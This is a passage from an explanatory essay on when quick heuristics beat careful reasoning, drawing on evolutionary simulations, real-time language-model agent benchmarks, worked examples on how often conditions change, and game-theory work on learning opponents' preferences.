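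Under indirect competition, players evolved to sample repeatedly, and they took more samples when the urn's contents varied more. They earned 3.12 on average, close to the maximum of 3.33 and well above the 2.5 that random choice would have earned. Under direct competition, they sampled less and adjusted less to the variation, but still earned 3.01 out of a possible 3.125. Under extreme competition, they decided after a single sample, even when one sample was unreliable, and earned 2.49.

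Delay is so dangerous in the last case because a player with a valuable urn can end the game at once by keeping it. An opponent who wanted that urn but asked for another sample can no longer get it. If the opponent had tried to take the urn at the same moment, it would have had an even chance of getting it.

Hintze and colleagues conclude that too much competition prevents the evolution of good decisions. The drop in sampling supports this, but the average payoff of 2.49 is weaker evidence than it looks. In the extreme game, two players always divide the same two urns between them, so two equally good players would average 2.5 even if they made perfect decisions. Hintze and colleagues also report that the evolved players chose no better than the randomly generated opponents they met, which is better evidence for their conclusion.

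Careful reasoning fares better in the direct game. Players had to hurry, but they could still take more than one sample, and they came close to the best possible result. A race doesn't always favour the fastest possible decision. How much thinking is worthwhile depends on what a player loses when its rival acts first.

### AI agents against the clock

Language models can compete in real races of this kind. A larger model usually makes better decisions but takes longer, so a smaller model on the same hardware can act more often. In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared models from the Qwen2.5 family in the fighting game Street Fighter and in a simulated stock market. They could also speed up a model by storing some of its numbers less precisely, but doing this too much makes its answers worse.

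In Street Fighter, models played matches against each other and earned ratings based on their wins. In the market, models reacted to short-lived gaps in the prices of Nvidia and Amazon shares, and faster models got better prices. The table gives some of the results, with model sizes in billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

| Contest | Model size | Response time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
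| Street Fighter | 1.5 | 142 milliseconds | Rating −1.25 |
| Street Fighter | 3 | 195 milliseconds | Rating 5.99 |
| Street Fighter | 7 | 354 milliseconds | Rating 2.33 |
| Trading | 7 | 394 milliseconds | 12.94% loss in a day |
| Trading | 7 | 619 milliseconds | 3.28% loss in a day |
| Trading | 14 | 713 milliseconds | 26.52% gain in a day |
| Trading | 14 | 1,302 milliseconds | 17.20% gain in a day |

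The middle-sized model won the fighting game. The 7-billion-parameter model was too slow, and the smallest one chose poor moves. Responding in less than about 200 milliseconds brought no benefit, because the game can carry out only about five actions a second.

Kang and colleagues also had the 3-billion-parameter model play against a slower, more precise version of itself. The faster version won 80 per cent of matches with a response time of 200 milliseconds. When they cut its response time to 178 milliseconds by reducing its precision further, it won only 12.5 per cent because its decisions became much worse.

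In trading, the largest model won despite being the slowest. Speeding it up slightly increased its profit, but speeding up the 7-billion model increased its losses because it made bad trades faster. The models did not have equal resources, since the 14-billion model ran on several graphics processors. The price data also came from only one day. The Street Fighter result is better evidence in favor of heuristics, although a small model is only a rough stand-in for a heuristic. All the models chose moves in a similar way, and none of the comparisons tested a rule of thumb against long reasoning.

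*StreamDecisionBench* (2026) comes closer to that comparison, testing newer models on streams of text that keep changing while the models decide. Jev, a fast model, had a timed score 6.4 to 13 points higher than those of three slower models, Luna, Terra and Astra, on their low-effort settings, even though its accuracy without time limits was 27.5 to 37.5 points lower. Delay held back the slower models, while Jev lost points mostly through poor judgement.

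The benchmark also tested two of the slower models without reasoning before they answered. Terra's typical response became 0.77 seconds faster, its untimed accuracy was still 81.9 per cent, and its timed score rose to within 3 points of Jev's. Luna became 1.13 seconds faster, but its untimed accuracy fell by 46.4 points and its timed score dropped to 30.9 per cent. Skipping the reasoning helped only the model whose quick answers were still accurate.

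### Combining fast and slow thinking

The AI tests so far made each contestant settle on one speed. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested whether an agent does better with fast and slow components running at the same time. They used three simple video games that advance at a fixed rate. In Freeway, the player crosses a road full of moving cars. In Snake, the player steers a growing snake towards food that soon disappears. In Overcooked, the player prepares soup with a partner it doesn't control.

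The reactive agent used the language model DeepSeek V3 to make a quick decision at every step. The planning agent used DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, to work out a series of moves, even if the game advanced several steps before the agent finished. The combined agent, AgileThinker, ran both models in parallel. Its reactive part chose a move at every step, using the latest state of the game and whatever the planner had written so far.

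Wen and colleagues made each game advance after a fixed number of tokens, so that the measure of time didn't depend on hardware. Scores run from 0 to 1, averaged over the three games. As the games became harder, the reactive agent's score fell from 0.89 to 0.15, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.88 to 0.50. As the time for each step shrank from 32,000 tokens to 4,000, the planner's score fell from 0.92 to 0.05, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.90 to 0.58.

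The planner failed because it followed outdated plans. In one case, the snake moved while the planner was thinking, so the planned move steered it into a wall. The reactive agent, by contrast, went for the nearest food and trapped itself, although the planner had already worked out that this food led to a collision.

Wen and colleagues repeated the comparison in actual time, allowing six minutes for each step.

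| Agent | Freeway | Snake | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Planning | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| AgileThinker | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.89 |

The quick agent beat the careful one in all three games, and AgileThinker, which combines the two, beat both. But it used more computation than the others in the same time, because it ran its two models in parallel. With 8,000 tokens of time per step, it did best when its reactive part could use about 5,000 tokens in Freeway and 2,000 in the other games, on top of the planner's 8,000. Some of its lead may therefore come from the extra computation.

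The planner had also never learned to work under time pressure. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to do so in Snake and in Frogger, another game about crossing a busy road. During training, the game kept moving while the model reasoned, and the model received new information as it reasoned so that it could revise its decision. The time allowed for each step started at 1,600 tokens and gradually shrank.

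Schneider and colleagues compared this agent with others they had built from the same model. One had learned to play in games that waited for its moves. Another had learned to choose moves without reasoning, which makes it a good example of a fitted rule. When the time for each step fell from 400 tokens to 50, the agent trained on games that waited lost at least 97 per cent of its reward. The agent trained under time pressure lost 18 per cent on the kinds of task it had practised and 31 per cent on a new kind.

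Time pressure didn't affect the agent that never reasoned, but its rewards were low throughout. Even at 50 tokens per step, the agent trained under time pressure did at least as well as that agent, and on familiar tasks it led by an average of 33 per cent. It also beat a version of AgileThinker that was based on the same small model but trained only in games that paused while it thought. So one mind that has learned when to stop thinking can outperform a combination of two that haven't learned this.

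This is the fairest of the real-time comparisons, because the agents started from the same model and trained for the same number of steps, although reasoning would have used more computation per step. It is also the least favourable to heuristics. The agent that reasoned won on familiar tasks at every speed tested, and the agent without reasoning fell further behind on new tasks, where its average reward dropped by 28 per cent.

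However, neither game had an opponent who could take the prize first, so a late move wasn't always fatal. Fifty tokens also leave room for a sentence or two of reasoning, and the experiment didn't test intervals too short for any reasoning, where a trained reflex would have its clearest advantage.

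## How long conditions must stay stable

Snake and Frogger put agents under time pressure, but the rules of each game never changed. When conditions do change, a mind earns less until it adapts, and one that adapts slowly can lose a contest it was winning. This can happen even if neither competitor can cause the changes or choose their timing, as with a drought or a new tax.

### Measuring stability

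Whether conditions are stable depends on how often they change, how long each mind takes to adapt, and when results are compared. If a country changes its tax code every ten years, conditions are stable for an accountant who needs a month to learn the new rules, but not for a company that needs eight years to rebuild its software. If the two compare results at the end of this year and no change is due until next year, the time they need to adapt doesn't matter.

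The interval a mind needs also depends on how much more it earns than its rivals between changes. In an example with invented numbers, a fitted rule earns 10 points a round, but only 2 in each of the 50 rounds after a change. A careful reasoner earns 9, because thinking uses some of its resources, and drops to 2 for only 5 rounds, because it can revise part of its model without relearning the rest. A crude rule earns 3 in every round. If a change comes every L rounds, the totals from one change to the next are

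fitted rule: 10 × (L − 50) + 2 × 50 = 10L − 400

reasoner: 9 × (L − 5) + 2 × 5 = 9L − 35

crude rule: 3L

The first formula applies when L is at least 50 and the second when L is at least 5. With shorter intervals, the mind never recovers and earns 2 in every round.

The reasoner beats the crude rule when 9L − 35 is more than 3L, or when L is above about 5.8. The fitted rule beats the reasoner when 10L − 400 is more than 9L − 35, or when L is above 365. So the crude rule wins below about 6 rounds, the reasoner between 6 and 365, and the fitted rule above 365.

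| Rounds between changes | Fitted rule, points per round | Reasoner, points per round | Crude rule, points per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 7.3 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 6.0 | 8.7 | 3.0 |
| 365 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 9.6 | 9.0 | 3.0 |

With a change every 100 rounds, the fitted rule earns its full 10 points half of the time and still finishes far behind the reasoner. To win, it needs an interval more than seven times its refit time. In general,

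interval needed = extra loss per change ÷ lead per round between changes

In this example, the fitted rule loses 400 points each time conditions change, and the reasoner loses 35. The fitted rule otherwise gains 1 point a round on the reasoner, so it needs 365 rounds between changes to break even. If it recovered in 25 rounds instead of 50, it would need only 165. If retraining it after each change used resources worth another 200 points, it would need 565.

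The pattern of changes has a smaller effect. If changes came at random, equally likely in every round, the thresholds would fall to average intervals of about 3 and 337 rounds, because some changes would arrive while a mind was still recovering from the last one and had less to lose.

In a short contest, a single change can decide the result. Over 200 rounds without a change, the fitted rule beats the reasoner 2,000 points to 1,800. With one change halfway through, the reasoner wins 1,765 to 1,600. If the change comes in the last 29 rounds, the fitted rule still wins, because the contest ends before it loses its lead.

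### The stable-world principle

Gigerenzer seems to hold the opposite view of stability. His "stable-world principle", set out in *Psychological AI* (2023), is that complex algorithms work best when a problem is well defined, conditions are stable and data are plentiful, while human intelligence evolved to deal with uncertainty and does so with simple heuristics. If he is right, stability should favour elaborate methods over heuristics.

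The principle draws on a distinction between small and large worlds. In a small world, such as a lottery, the chooser knows everything that could happen and what would follow. In a large world, some of this is unknown or changes unexpectedly, so nobody can list every possibility and assign probabilities that add up to 1.

Gigerenzer compares two choices with the same statistics. Among several hundred cars of two makes, one Volvo and a dozen Saabs have broken down, and a neighbour says his new Volvo has just broken down too. One more case hardly changes the record, so a buyer should probably still choose the Volvo. In the second choice, a parent decides whether a child should play in the river or climb trees. Among many hundred children, one has had an accident in the river and a dozen have fallen from trees, and a neighbour says a crocodile ate her child in the river yesterday. The river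 still has fewer recorded accidents, but the parent has good reason to think the record no longer applies.

His main evidence comes from Google's attempt to predict flu. Its engineers analysed 50 million search terms, tested 450 million algorithms and chose one that used 45 variables to estimate how many visits to the doctor were for flu. They trained it on data from 2003 to 2007. When swine flu arrived in spring 2009, the algorithm underestimated visits for months, because its training data contained little summer flu. The engineers raised the number of variables to about 160, and the new version overestimated visits in 100 of 108 weeks. Google closed the service in 2015.

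Gigerenzer and colleagues used the same years to test a much simpler rule, which predicted that this week's share of visits would equal the most recent week's. Its average error was 9 per cent, against 20 per cent for Google's algorithm. However, the two methods didn't have equal data, because the simple rule started from the latest count of actual visits, while Google's algorithm estimated visits from searches.

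Other tests gave complex methods the record of past visits. In one, neither a neural network nor three other statistical models beat the simple rule at forecasting one to two weeks ahead, but the neural network did best at three to four weeks. In another, from February 2021 to May 2022, when Covid-19 had disrupted the spread of flu, the best method was exponential smoothing, which is also very simple. It moves its last estimate part of the way towards each new figure.

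### Fitted and crude rules

The distinction between fitted and crude rules removes part of the contradiction. Carlsmith's bond trader has instincts that suit one market, so the claim that heuristics win in stable conditions is about fitted rules. When Gigerenzer recommends heuristics for an uncertain world, he means more robust rules. Neth and Gigerenzer (2015), in *Heuristics*, write that uncertainty requires heuristics that are "robust rather than optimal", which comes close to describing a crude rule. In the worked example, the crude rule wins when changes are very frequent, and the fitted rule wins when they are rare.

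Part of the contradiction also comes from treating "complex" and "careful" as the same thing. Google's algorithm was complex, but its engineers had done most of the work in advance, using data from a particular period, so it resembled a fitted rule more than a careful reasoner. We would expect such a rule to fail, as it did in 2009, when conditions change faster than it can recover.

But the heuristics that Gigerenzer recommends are not all crude. Repeating last week's figure did well because it recovers from a change almost immediately. Suppose a fourth competitor earns 7 points a round and drops to 2 for only one round after a change. It earns 7L − 5 points between changes, so it beats both the crude rule and the reasoner when L is between 2 and 14. So a heuristic can have a short refit time and still earn more than a crude rule.

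The dispute over stable conditions is harder to resolve. Gigerenzer gives chess and Go as examples of stable problems on which complex algorithms excel, and Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 by calculating enormous numbers of moves. The fitted rule in the example wins when changes are more than 365 rounds apart, but only because it earns 10 points to the reasoner's 9. If the reasoner earned 11 between changes, it would beat the fitted rule however far apart the changes were. When conditions stay stable for long, a flexible model also has time to collect data and overtake a simple rule, as it did after 12 observations in the earlier example of bias and variance. The fitted rule then needs some other advantage, such as using less energy or acting faster.

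The middle range is also disputed. The example assumes that the reasoner can work out what has changed and recover in 5 rounds, but in a large world it might not be able to. If it took 50 rounds, like the fitted rule, it would never come first. The crude rule would win below about 57 rounds and the fitted rule above that. So how much reasoning helps in a changing world depends on how quickly the reasoner can make sense of conditions nobody foresaw.

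The interval between changes is only part of what Gigerenzer means by stability. A more recent version of the principle, in *Artificial intelligence should genuinely support clinical reasoning and decision making*, requires both that the environment is predictable from observations and that it doesn't evolve unexpectedly. A lottery produces a new result every week but meets the second condition because its odds stay the same.

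### Which part of the environment changes

The example assumes that everything changes at once. In real environments, some regularities last longer than others, and a change affects a rule only if the rule relies on what changed. Todd and Goodie studied this in *Testing the Ecological Rationality of Base Rate Neglect*, using simulated agents that each made 10,000 predictions. Each time, the agent saw one of two cues, such as dark clouds or a clear sky, and predicted which of two events would follow, such as rain or no rain.

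Two features of the environment could change. The base rate is how often each event happens, such as how often it rains. Cue accuracy is how reliably the cue goes with the event, such as how often dark clouds come before rain. Each took a new random value at intervals of 10, 50, 100, 500, 1,000 or 5,000 events, which made 36 combinations of intervals. The table shows the share of correct predictions for a Bayesian rule that used both kinds of information and for two simpler rules that each used only one.

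| Rule | All environments | Base rates change at least 10 times as often | Cue accuracy changes at least 10 times as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 73% | 74% | 74% |
| Cue accuracy only | 66% | 72% | 59% |
| Base rates only | 66% | 59% | 72% |

Each simple rule came close to the Bayesian one when the information it ignored was the part that kept changing. An agent that ignores how often it rains loses little if its record of past rain is usually out of date. Neither simple rule beat the Bayesian one, so the results support using them only if the effort saved by ignoring the extra information outweighs a difference of two percentage points.

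Todd and Goodie believe that base rates usually change more than cue accuracy does. For example, the number of measles cases varies by year and place, but red spots remain a good sign of measles. Where people create the cues, Todd and Goodie expect cue accuracy to change more than base rates, especially if the person giving a signal and the person reading it have different interests.

A fifth strategy adjusted the strength of the link between cues and events after each error. It predicted better than even the Bayesian rule when both features changed every 50 events. The Bayesian rule discounted older events at a fixed rate, whether or not anything had changed. A better reasoner might have noticed a change and discarded the old data, so the simulation doesn't show the best that careful reasoning could do.

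### Learning and inherited behaviour

Biologists similarly ask when animals should inherit fixed behaviour and when each animal should learn for itself. Inherited behaviour is a fitted rule that takes many generations to refit. *On the Evolution of Learning* (Bergman and Feldman, 1994) summarises David Stephens's 1991 proposal that learning is useful when conditions change between generations but stay regular within each one.

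Suppose, with invented numbers, that an animal makes 20 choices in its life between two foods, only one of which is nourishing. A learner guesses the first 4 times and then always chooses correctly, so it gets about 18 right. An animal with an inherited preference gets all 20 right if the preference still suits conditions and none if it doesn't. The inherited preference is better on average if it suits conditions in more than 90 per cent of generations. If an animal makes only 8 choices, a learner gets about 6 right and this threshold falls to 75 per cent.

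Very rapid change also removes the advantage of learning. If the nourishing food switched every 4 choices, a learner that needed 4 choices to find it again would always be guessing. An animal that stuck to one food would be right just as often without having to learn anything. Learning therefore does best at intermediate rates of change, as the reasoner does in the example with three competitors.

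This theory is hard to test. Dunlap and Stephens noted in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference* (2009) that there were few hard facts about how learning evolves. Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo add in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment* (2019) that comparisons between species require assumptions about past environments that researchers often can't check. They also note that "change" has different meanings in different models.

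One solution is to control the environment while animals evolve. Dunlap and Stephens did this with fruit flies in *Experimental evolution of prepared learning* (2014). They paired an unpleasant taste with a colour or an odour over dozens of generations, as *Origins of Knowledge* describes, and varied how reliable each signal was. Dunlap told her university's news site, UMSL (2014), that some populations evolved to learn better about odour than colour and others the reverse, as the researchers' model had predicted.

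Evolution can therefore fit a learning process to an environment, just as it can fit a fixed behaviour. A fly that learns easily about odour may be slow to adjust if colour becomes the better guide. But this experiment varied the reliability of signals rather than the interval between changes, so we can't infer from it how long conditions must stay stable for an inherited preference to win. Dunlap's laboratory has also studied patterns of change, but according to Cognition on the Wing's *experimental evolution of cognition*, the laboratory lost its evolved populations when it closed during the pandemic.

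### When rapid change favours simple organisms

Frequent change can favour simple behaviour even if complexity uses no extra resources. Rappeport and Nitzan (2025), in *Fitness and Overfitness*, simulated populations in which each type of organism has its own rule for responding to cues such as temperature. They define a type's complexity as the number of adjustable values in its rule. The environment has a best response to every cue, and organisms whose responses are closer to it leave more offspring. From one generation to the next,

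new share of a type ∝ old share × fitness

Bayesian updating has the same form, with hypotheses in place of types. A hypothesis gains probability when it predicts the evidence well, just as a type gains members when it suits the environment. The population can therefore learn even though its individual members do not.

In a stable environment, the types that took over were usually about as complex as the rule that determined the best response. Simpler types couldn't produce the right responses. The fittest organism in each generation usually came from the most complex group, but much of its success came from matching that generation's cues and noise. A different member of the group did best in the next generation. Rappeport and Nitzan call this "overfitness", after the overfitting that makes flexible models predict badly.

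Simpler groups grew fastest for a period before the right type took over. To see why, suppose, with invented numbers, that a simple group and a complex group start at the same size. Every member of the simple group has a fitness of 1. The complex group has 100 types, one with a fitness of 1.2 and the rest with 0.9. The complex group shrinks at first because most of its types do badly, but its best type keeps growing, and after 25 generations the complex group overtakes the simple one.

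Now suppose the environment changes after 20 generations and a different complex type becomes the best. By then the complex group is about half the size of the simple one, and its new best type has become rare. After another 20 generations it is about a tenth the size. The complex group always contains the best type, but the environment changes before that type can spread.

Rappeport and Nitzan also found in their simulations that the faster the environment changed, the simpler the types that took over. In one set of tests, they added a group making up 1 per cent of the population and changed the environment about once every five generations. Only simple groups could spread from this small start.

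Change is especially harmful in the model because how well a type does in one environment is unrelated to how well it does in the next, and organisms can't sense which environment they are in. Rappeport and Nitzan note that organisms able to sense this might have an advantage, as when an animal notices the season and adjusts. The model also leaves out new mutations and organisms' effects on each other's fitness, so it can't represent an arms race between rivals. Its evidence for the crude rule's advantage under rapid change therefore doesn't cover contests with a reasoner who can detect that change.

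Difficult environments favour complex strategies, even though frequent change favours simple ones. In *Computational evolution of decision-making strategies*, Kvam, Cesario and colleagues (2015) let simulated brains evolve for 10,000 generations in environments of constant difficulty. Each brain received up to 100 noisy signals and had to decide which of two sources they came from. The simulation did not penalise larger brains.

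In the easiest environments, the brains evolved to have about 15 to 20 connections and relied mostly on the last few signals, much as a heuristic would. In the hardest, they had nearly 35 connections and used a longer series of signals. Conditions were equally stable in both cases, which is further evidence that stability alone doesn't make heuristics win. But because larger brains used no extra resources, the simulations left out one of the main reasons to prefer a heuristic.

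### How much of the past to use

A mind in a changing environment also has to decide how much old information to use. Lo and Zhang (2021), in *The evolutionary origin of Bayesian heuristics and finite memory*, modelled a population whose members build shelters either by a river or on a plateau. Those by the river reproduce only if it is sunny, and those on the plateau only if it rains. Each individual inherits a rule for choosing a site based on past weather, and the rules that lead to more offspring become more common.

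When the chance of sun followed a stable pattern, the population evolved behaviour that resembled Bayesian inference, although no individual could reason. Lo and Zhang then mixed a process that depended on a fixed number of past states with one that drifted at random without returning to an average. Individuals estimated the next state by averaging a certain number of recent ones, and Lo and Zhang used the simulation to find which number produced the fastest growth over 30,000 generations.

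With little drift, the best memory was as long as the period that influenced the weather. As drift increased, the best memory shortened, covering only one or two past states in most of the settings tested. Remembering more used no extra resources in this part of the model, so limited brainpower can't explain the result. Old observations were harmful because they described conditions that no longer existed.

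The arithmetic resembles that of bias and variance. Suppose a quantity drifts at random from one round to the next, and a mind predicts its next value by averaging the last m noisy observations. If the noise has variance s and each step of the drift has variance v, the expected squared error is

s/m + v × (m + 1)(2m + 1)/(6m)

A longer memory reduces the first term by averaging out noise but increases the second by including older values. The table uses invented numbers, with s = 12 throughout.

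| Observations averaged (m) | Error with slow drift (v = 1) | Error with fast drift (v = 12) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0 | 24.0 |
| 2 | 7.3 | 21.0 |
| 6 | 4.5 | 32.3 |
| 12 | 5.5 | 55.2 |

It is best to remember six observations when drift is slow and two when it is fast. But Lo and Zhang's model and this example both give every remembered observation the same weight. A mind can do better by using all its observations and giving older ones less weight. With slow drift, the best method is to move the last estimate a quarter of the way towards each new observation, which reduces the error to 4. This is exponential smoothing, which did best in the flu forecasts of 2021 and 2022. The best calculation here is also a very simple rule, because it needs to store only one number.

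The best fraction depends on how fast conditions are changing. If drift speeds up from v = 1 to v = 12 and the mind still moves its estimate only a quarter of the way toward each new observation, its error rises to about 29. Averaging the last two observations would give an error of 21, and moving about 62 per cent of the way would give 19.4. A reasoner could switch to the larger fraction once it noticed the faster drift, but it would need several rounds of noisy observations to notice.

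## What carries over when conditions change

The example with three competitors assumes that a reasoner recovers from a change much faster than a fitted rule does. The usual argument is that a reasoner knows how the parts of a situation work and can recombine them, while a stored response suits only the situation in which the mind learned it.

Suppose a town has five neighbourhoods on each side of a river, and two bridges. A driver who has memorised the best route between every two neighbourhoods knows 45 routes, 25 of which cross the river. If one bridge closes, up to 25 of these routes become useless. A driver with a map can cross out the closed bridge and work out new routes over the other one. But this driver had to learn to read the map, and has to plan every journey, which takes longer than remembering a route.

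How a mind organises its knowledge also affects how much it has to revise. In Todd and Goodie's measles example, suppose 1 per cent of children have measles, and red spots appear on 90 per cent of those children and 1 per cent of the others. A child with spots has a 48 per cent chance of having measles. In an outbreak that affects 10 per cent of children, the chance rises to 91 per cent. A doctor who remembers how common measles is, and how often children with and without it have spots, has to revise only the first number. If the doctor instead remembers how common spots are, and how likely measles is with and without them, all three numbers have to be revised.

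*An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) tested whether models that run from cause to effect adapt faster than models that run from effect to cause, using one cause and one effect. They were faster by a large factor when the change was to the cause, as in the outbreak. When the change was to the effect, the models that run from effect to cause were, in some cases, consistently faster, so knowing what causes what doesn't guarantee a quicker recovery.

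The doctor also has to realise that there is an outbreak. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) proposes a planner that represents the world as separate parts and treats a change as an alteration to some of them. The planner tracks how likely each possible change is, so it can keep planning while the exact change is still uncertain.

### Models as investments

John Wentworth argues in *Gears-Level Models are Capital Investments* that knowledge of a system's internal structure, which he calls a gears-level model, takes a lot of work to acquire but saves work every time someone uses it. He contrasts it with black-box methods, which find something that works without explaining why.

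His main example is a maze. The usual method is to try a path, continue if it seems to lead towards the exit, and turn back at a dead end. Another method is to look first for a chain of walls with only one opening. The shortest route between two points on opposite sides of the chain must go through that opening. Finding the chain may take as long as solving the maze, so it isn't worth doing for a single trip, but it can help with later trips between other points.

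Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ordinary search takes 10 minutes. Finding the chain takes 30 minutes and cuts each search to 5 minutes, so it saves time after six trips. Someone who remembers a route can repeat it in 1 minute. The table shows the total time for 12 trips.

| What changes | Remember old routes | Search each time | Find the chain first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 minutes | 120 minutes | 90 minutes |
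| Start and finish, every trip | 120 minutes | 120 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Start and finish every trip, and walls every 3 trips | 120 minutes | 120 minutes | 180 minutes |

Memory works best when nothing changes, and the model works best when only the start and finish change. When the walls also change often, searching each time is better because the model goes out of date before it has saved enough work to justify building it. Gears-level insights, which Wentworth says tend to be permanent, last only as long as the structure they describe.

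He gives a business example in which the structure would probably last. A company that refinances car loans could test hundreds of ads and keep whichever works best, or it could study what happens to people with car loans. If it starts advertising somewhere else, it has to repeat the tests because different people will see the ads, but what it has learned about borrowers is more likely to remain true.

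People can also get good results without learning anything that carries over. In an experiment Wentworth describes, groups adjusted the weights on a wheel to make it roll down a ramp as fast as possible. They often found the best settings by trial and error, but their predictions about other settings hardly improved. If the ramp had changed, they might have had to start again.

One objection is that general heuristics are reusable too. Trial and error works on most mazes, as Wentworth accepts, and a company can test advertisements anywhere. His business example suggests the reply that only the method carries over, not its results, so the company has to pay for new tests after each change. This reply is good when tests are expensive, but weaker when a new search takes less work than a new model, as in the last row of the table.

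Another objection is that most models aren't worth the effort of building them. *When Gears Go Wrong*, a short talk by mr-hire, recommended building deep models only in one's main field and for one's most important problems. Elsewhere, mr-hire suggested learning what kinds of problem a theory applies to and what kinds of solution it gives, which might provide 80 per cent of the benefit for 20 per cent of the effort. At that rate, five partial models would take as much effort as one full model. Someone who needed more detail later could learn it then or ask an expert.

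Ben Pace replied that models become easier to build as a person learns more of them. A fireman would take a long time to become a physicist, but might then learn biology quite quickly. Another listener, Phil Hazelden, doubted that people who know only a theory's inputs and outputs can tell when it will help. mr-hire accepted that deeper knowledge has more uses, but still thought that knowing only the inputs and outputs usually gave more benefit for the effort. Nobody offered data, and mr-hire was deliberately overstating a case against a view he mostly shared.

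Wentworth concedes that gears-level models often take too much effort to build. He says a start-up that must show growth within six months should use black-box methods, while a thousand-year-old vampire should care only about knowledge that lasts. Whether a gears-level model is worth building therefore depends on the time horizon.

His example of manioc, a root crop that contains cyanide, shows another risk of relying on models. People in South America developed an elaborate way to remove the poison, probably over hundreds of years, without knowing the chemistry. The Portuguese took the plant to Africa but left out the steps, which seemed to have no purpose, and people who ate too much of it over many years became ill. A reasoner who discards a fitted rule because nobody can explain it may do worse than someone who follows it blindly. But chemists now understand the poison, so they can test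 new recipes and breed safer plants, which the traditional rule could not help with.

### Learning what an opponent wants

Robalino and Robson (2016) made a similar argument mathematically in *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication*. They asked why people evolved the ability to work out what others want, and concluded that it helps when new situations keep arising.

In the simplest version of the model, one player chooses left or right, and a second player then chooses between the two outcomes on that side. Each player knows their own payoff from every outcome but not the other player's. Each game uses four outcomes drawn at random from a pool, and new outcomes join the pool over time. Each role has many players, pairings change every game, and everyone can see past games.

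Naive players treat every game as a separate problem. In a new game they consider only their own payoffs, for example by choosing the option with the higher average payoff (the Level-1 rule). If they have played the game before, the model lets them play it as well as possible. Sophisticated players record which outcomes the other player prefers and use this in any game where those outcomes appear.

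Suppose the left side offers the second player a choice between outcomes A and B, worth 10 and 1 to the first player. The right side offers C and D, worth 6 and 4. The averages are 5.5 and 5, so a naive first player goes left and gets 1 if the second player prefers B to A. A sophisticated player who has seen second players choose B over A in another game goes right and gets at least 4, even though this combination of four outcomes is new.

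This knowledge is useful because there are far fewer preferences to learn than games. With 20 outcomes, a second player might have to choose between any of 190 pairs, while there are 20^4, or 160,000, ways to assign outcomes to the four end points. If each game reveals the choice between a random pair, 1,000 games will reveal about 99 per cent of the preferences but include less than 1 per cent of the possible games. Adding one more outcome creates 20 new pairs but more than 34,000 new games.

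In Robalino and Robson's 2014 working version, a number α controls how fast new outcomes arrive. With m outcomes in the pool, people play about m^α games before the next one arrives, so a higher α means slower change. When players have two options each, sophisticated players win in the long run if

1 < α < 3

The lower limit on α is 1 because each new outcome creates about m new pairs, and below that limit players have too few games to learn them before another outcome arrives. The upper limit is 3 because there are m^4 possible games, and the total number played so far is at most about m^(α + 1). When α is below 3, the share of games that players have met before therefore shrinks towards zero as the pool grows.

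| Outcomes in the pool | Pairs to learn | Possible games | Games before the next outcome, α = 1 | Games before the next outcome, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 10,000 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 190 | 160,000 | 20 | 8,000 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 100,000,000 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

The range is wider when players have more options. With A options at each step, the upper limit is A² − 1, so going from two options to three raises it from 3 to 8. Within the range, the sophisticated players who respond best to others' preferences gradually take over the population.

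If new outcomes arrive too fast, both types face preferences or games they don't know, so the winner depends on how each type plays without that information. If they arrive too slowly, naive players have already met most games and may do just as well. These results resemble the three ranges in the example of the fitted rule, the reasoner and the crude rule.

### Why sophistication can survive a cost

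Sophisticated players keep their advantage even if thinking carries a small points penalty, because naive players never stop making mistakes. However well a naive rule suits some games, it will choose wrongly in a certain share of new ones. If it is wrong in 20 per cent of games and each mistake loses 3 points, it loses an average of 0.6 points a game. Sophisticated players eventually make almost no mistakes, so they stay ahead if the penalty for their extra thinking is less than 0.6 points a game.

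In Stahl (1993), less intelligent players who happened to use the right strategy could survive alongside smarter ones. But in Robalino and Robson's model, new games keep arriving, so no simple response to a player's own payoffs stays right. They add that sophisticated players may need less memory, because these players remember preferences between pairs of outcomes instead of whole games. If memory uses resources, counting it could increase their advantage.

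A general method can also save resources when situations vary but are not new. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton compared players who always take a fixed action with players who work out the best action for their goals in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*. With only one game, the fixed action won when working out the best action used more resources. With several games, simulated populations switched to the general method when storing a separate setting for each game used enough resources. For example, if a fixed response takes 3 units of resources per game and a general method takes 30 for all of them, the general method uses less once there are more than ten games.

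Robalino and Robson's model covers a limited kind of change, in which new outcomes arrive but people's preferences between the old ones stay the same. This is why past choices remain useful. The second players have no reason to hide what they want, because each is one of many and won't affect what others learn about the group. But in a long contest between two minds, a player might choose a worse outcome now to mislead its rival.

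### Whether people learn this way

Kimbrough, Robalino and Robson (2017), in *Applying “Theory of Mind”*, developed a simpler model and tested it on people. They calculated how many examples a player needs to reach a given level of accuracy. For a naive player, the number grows with the fourth power of the number of outcomes, so doubling the outcomes multiplies it by 16. For a player who learns preferences one pair at a time, it grows with the square, so doubling the outcomes multiplies it by 4. For a player who also assumes that preferences are consistent (someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C), doubling the outcomes only doubles it.

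The experiment involved 174 students, half of whom moved first. They played 90 rounds of the two-step game, with seven outcomes that could be combined into 105 different games. Players saw their own payoffs but not their partner's, and they changed partners at random. The researchers wanted to know how often first movers made the choice that was best if second movers followed their own interests.

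In pilot sessions, many people had earned fairly good payoffs by choosing the side with the higher average. The researchers therefore changed the mix of games without telling participants. After 15 rounds, they removed games in which one side was better for the first player whatever the second player did. After 30 rounds, they also removed games in which choosing the higher average gave the right answer.

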